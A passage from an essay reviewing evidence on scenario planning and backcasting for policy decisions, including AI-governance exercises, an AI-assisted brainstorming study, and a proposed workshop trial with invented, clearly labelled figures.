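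At the port, 288 of 404 judgements changed after the morning session. When a group had found an investment useful in its scenario, 63% of the changed judgements became more favourable, compared with 47% across all investments. When the group had found an investment wasteful, 69% of the changed judgements became less favourable. Experts who had been certain beforehand changed only 37% of their judgements.

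The researchers assigned the experts to different futures at random, and after they had spent a morning on one, their advice shifted towards whatever suited it. Officials who spend a morning on the hot mess would probably become keener on expiry dates for emergency bans, while those who spend it on a coup by the owners of a closed model would favour open models. This should worry anyone who uses a single backward scenario, because an organiser can strongly influence the recommendation by choosing the ending.

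The afternoon session had a different effect, shifting choices toward flexibility. At a federal agency, 27 experts chose among four ways to fund 13 kinds of infrastructure, from paying for specific projects to setting aside money for later decisions. After considering several scenarios, they chose the least flexible option 50% of the time, down from 65%. Support for one of the more flexible options rose from 12% to 23%.

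Phadnis and colleagues had no comparison group, because the agencies wanted every expert's advice. Some of the changes would have happened anyway, since people who answer the same questions twice rarely give identical answers. The researchers also identified the more flexible options in their questionnaire, which may have encouraged people to choose them. Flexibility is valuable only if somebody later uses it. A law that lets a regulator tighten or loosen limits on AI models is better than a fixed ban if the regulator pays attention, but may be worse if the regulator doesn't.

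In a laboratory study of 252 graduate management students, *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning*, Meissner and Wulf (2013) found that scenario planning reduced framing bias, the tendency to choose differently when the same facts are worded differently. They also found that it improved decision quality more than traditional planning tools did. However, Phadnis and colleagues point out that the students rated the quality of their own decisions, and people who have just worked through an elaborate method may well feel they have decided wisely.

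Healey and Hodgkinson (2024), in *Overcoming strategic persistence*, avoided this problem by using a business game in which players had to change strategy to win. Players who imagined several futures for their industry were more likely to believe in a new strategy and therefore to switch to the winning one. The exercise thus led to better choices, not just different ones, at least in a game whose designers knew which strategy would win. It helped less when players had done very well with their old strategy. If the same is true of governments, officials whose AI policy has worked so far will be the hardest to persuade to change it.

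Interviewing participants beforehand may help an organiser judge whether an exercise is likely to change anything. *Scenario planning interventions in organizations* (2007) compares a successful exercise in one organisation with a failed one in another, and concludes that such interviews can help show how receptive an organisation will be. A few interviews take little effort, although two cases can't establish a rule.

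### Better outcomes

In the best-known success story, Shell took up scenario planning in the late 1960s and coped well when oil prices jumped in 1973. By 1981, 38% of the thousand largest American companies reported using the method. But Shell's success proves little unless we know how many companies used scenarios and did badly. Phadnis and colleagues also mention a 2001 study in which companies that used scenario planning grew faster and made higher profits. They note that this may be because strong companies are more likely to take up scenario planning.

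The most useful evidence on backcasting comes from *Backcasting for a sustainable future* (Quist, 2007), a doctoral thesis that traced three Dutch projects five to ten years after they ended. In each project, companies, officials, researchers and campaigners had agreed on a desirable future and planned first steps towards it. The projects were about alternatives to meat, ways for households to eat more sustainably, and ways to combine farming with nature, recreation and water management on the same land.

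Quist carried out about 30 interviews and searched documents for activities that had grown out of the projects. The household project had led to very little. The other two had led to a good deal of research, some government activity and, for meat alternatives, investment by food companies in new products. Even so, all of this was still on a small scale and nowhere near transforming the Dutch food system. The government provided most of the money for the follow-up.

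The projects that led to more follow-up had support from senior people in the participating organisations, somebody who kept promoting the vision, and participants who contributed money or staff time. They also concentrated on a single vision, and Quist thinks having several visions hinders follow-up. This conflicts with the usual advice to test a policy against several futures. Perhaps groups need several futures to judge a policy but a single shared vision to build something. However, there were only three projects, and they differed in too many ways to tell which differences mattered.

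Quist had worked on the meat project and run the household one himself. His familiarity with them may have made him quick to see their influence, though to his credit he reports how little came of the household project. He did not compare the meat industry with similar industries that had no backcasting project, so some of the investment in meat alternatives might have happened anyway.

Outcomes are even harder to judge when a scenario ends in catastrophe. Quist could count what food companies spent on a new meat substitute, but if there is no war between the United States and China by 2035, nobody will know whether an exercise in 2027 helped to prevent it. Evaluators will have to settle for smaller results they can observe, such as whether a government had a working plan for disconnecting infected machines when the next large cyberattack came.

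### Tests on AI questions

In *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment*, Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia (2026) studied teams looking for the effects of new AI products. They considered backcasting but chose two other methods, both of which worked better than unstructured brainstorming. In the "futures wheel", a forward method, a team starts from a product in wide use and keeps asking what happens next. In "empathy mapping", the team imagines what a particular person would see, hear, think and feel.

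The researchers ran ten workshops with 54 people, and some teams had an AI tool that could offer hints, add ideas and sort them into groups. For a chatbot companion, teams with the tool listed 96 risks and teams without it listed 80. Outside raters found the AI-assisted teams' risks more plausible, at 3.86 against 3.56 on a five-point scale. For a system that allocates kidneys to transplant patients, the tool made little difference to the number of risks (46 against 42) or their plausibility. The researchers built the tool on GPT-4.1, a model from 2025, and a current model might help more with the kidney system.

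People tended to think of societal, longer-term risks, while the AI mostly suggested faults in the model itself. An author who asks an AI for the causes of a hot mess should therefore check whether its answer leaves out voters, allies and slow changes in institutions. One participant noticed that teammates became less critical of the tool's suggestions when time was short.

Teams that used the tool for the chatbot found more risks but ended up less anxious about the chatbot and more willing to recommend it to a friend. They had also listed more remedies (78 versus 54), and Veinott's students also regained confidence once they had proposed solutions. That reassurance is justified only if someone carries out the remedies.

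The study does not cover backward scenarios or government decisions. The AI Futures Project reports that writing a scenario changed its own policy priorities, and RAND's players asked for many plans that they thought the government lacked, but neither is a change in government policy. To trace such a change to an exercise, a researcher would need an official document from before the exercise that lacks the idea, a later one that includes it, and a participant who can explain how it got there.

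### A trial with numbers

An organiser could test a backward scenario on 120 officials and analysts, divided at random into 20 groups of six. Everyone reads the same briefing on AI, China and emergency powers. Ten groups spend three hours discussing it and listing what could go wrong. The other ten also read the hot-mess story and spend their three hours working back from the war. The briefing has to state the story's main mechanism plainly, for example that a government that hides its best models may frighten its rivals. Otherwise only the groups that read the story would be told about it.

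Before and after the session, each person works alone to list possible causes of the war, estimate its probability and divide 100 points among ten policies. Afterwards they also forecast ten events due within a year. Two people who don't know which participants read the story count the causes that each person listed only after the session and that didn't appear in the briefing or the story. A panel judges which of these are plausible. Six months later the organiser asks everyone for a document, budget request or set of minutes in which they used an idea from the session.

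The results might look like this (all the figures are invented):

| Measure | Briefing only (60 people) | Briefing and story (60 people) |
|---|---|---|
| New causes per person | 2.0 | 3.1 |
| New causes per person that the panel found plausible | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| Average probability of the war | 6% before, 8% after | 6% before, 15% after |
| Average Brier score on the one-year forecasts | 0.19 | 0.22 |
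| People who moved at least 20 points between policies | 15 | 27 |
| People who had used an idea six months later | 4 | 7 |

The story led people to find 55% more causes, but only 25% more plausible ones, a gain of 0.3 per person. The estimated probability of war rose by nine percentage points among people who read the story and by two among the rest, so the story seems to have added about seven points without adding any facts. Readers' forecasts also had slightly higher (worse) Brier scores. On these figures, the organiser would have reason to keep using the story to find causes, have a panel remove the implausible ones, and stop asking participants for probabilities straight afterwards.

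More people changed their priorities after reading the story, 45% against 25%. This difference of 20 percentage points is less certain than it looks, because people in the same group influence one another. If a tenth of the variation in their answers comes from which group they were in, each set of 60 people provides only as much information as

60 ÷ (1 + 5 × 0.1) = 40

independent people. The 95% confidence interval for the difference then runs from about 0 to 40 points, so the story may have changed a great many priorities or hardly any. The gap in later use, seven people against four, could easily be luck.

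Halving that margin of error would take about four times as many people, or 480. That is a lot for one workshop but not for an organisation like RAND, which has run hundreds of simulations and could give some groups only the briefing. A facilitator with only 12 officials can't measure any of these effects reliably, but can still collect lists of causes and priorities before and after the session, then telephone all 12 six months later to ask what they did with the lists.
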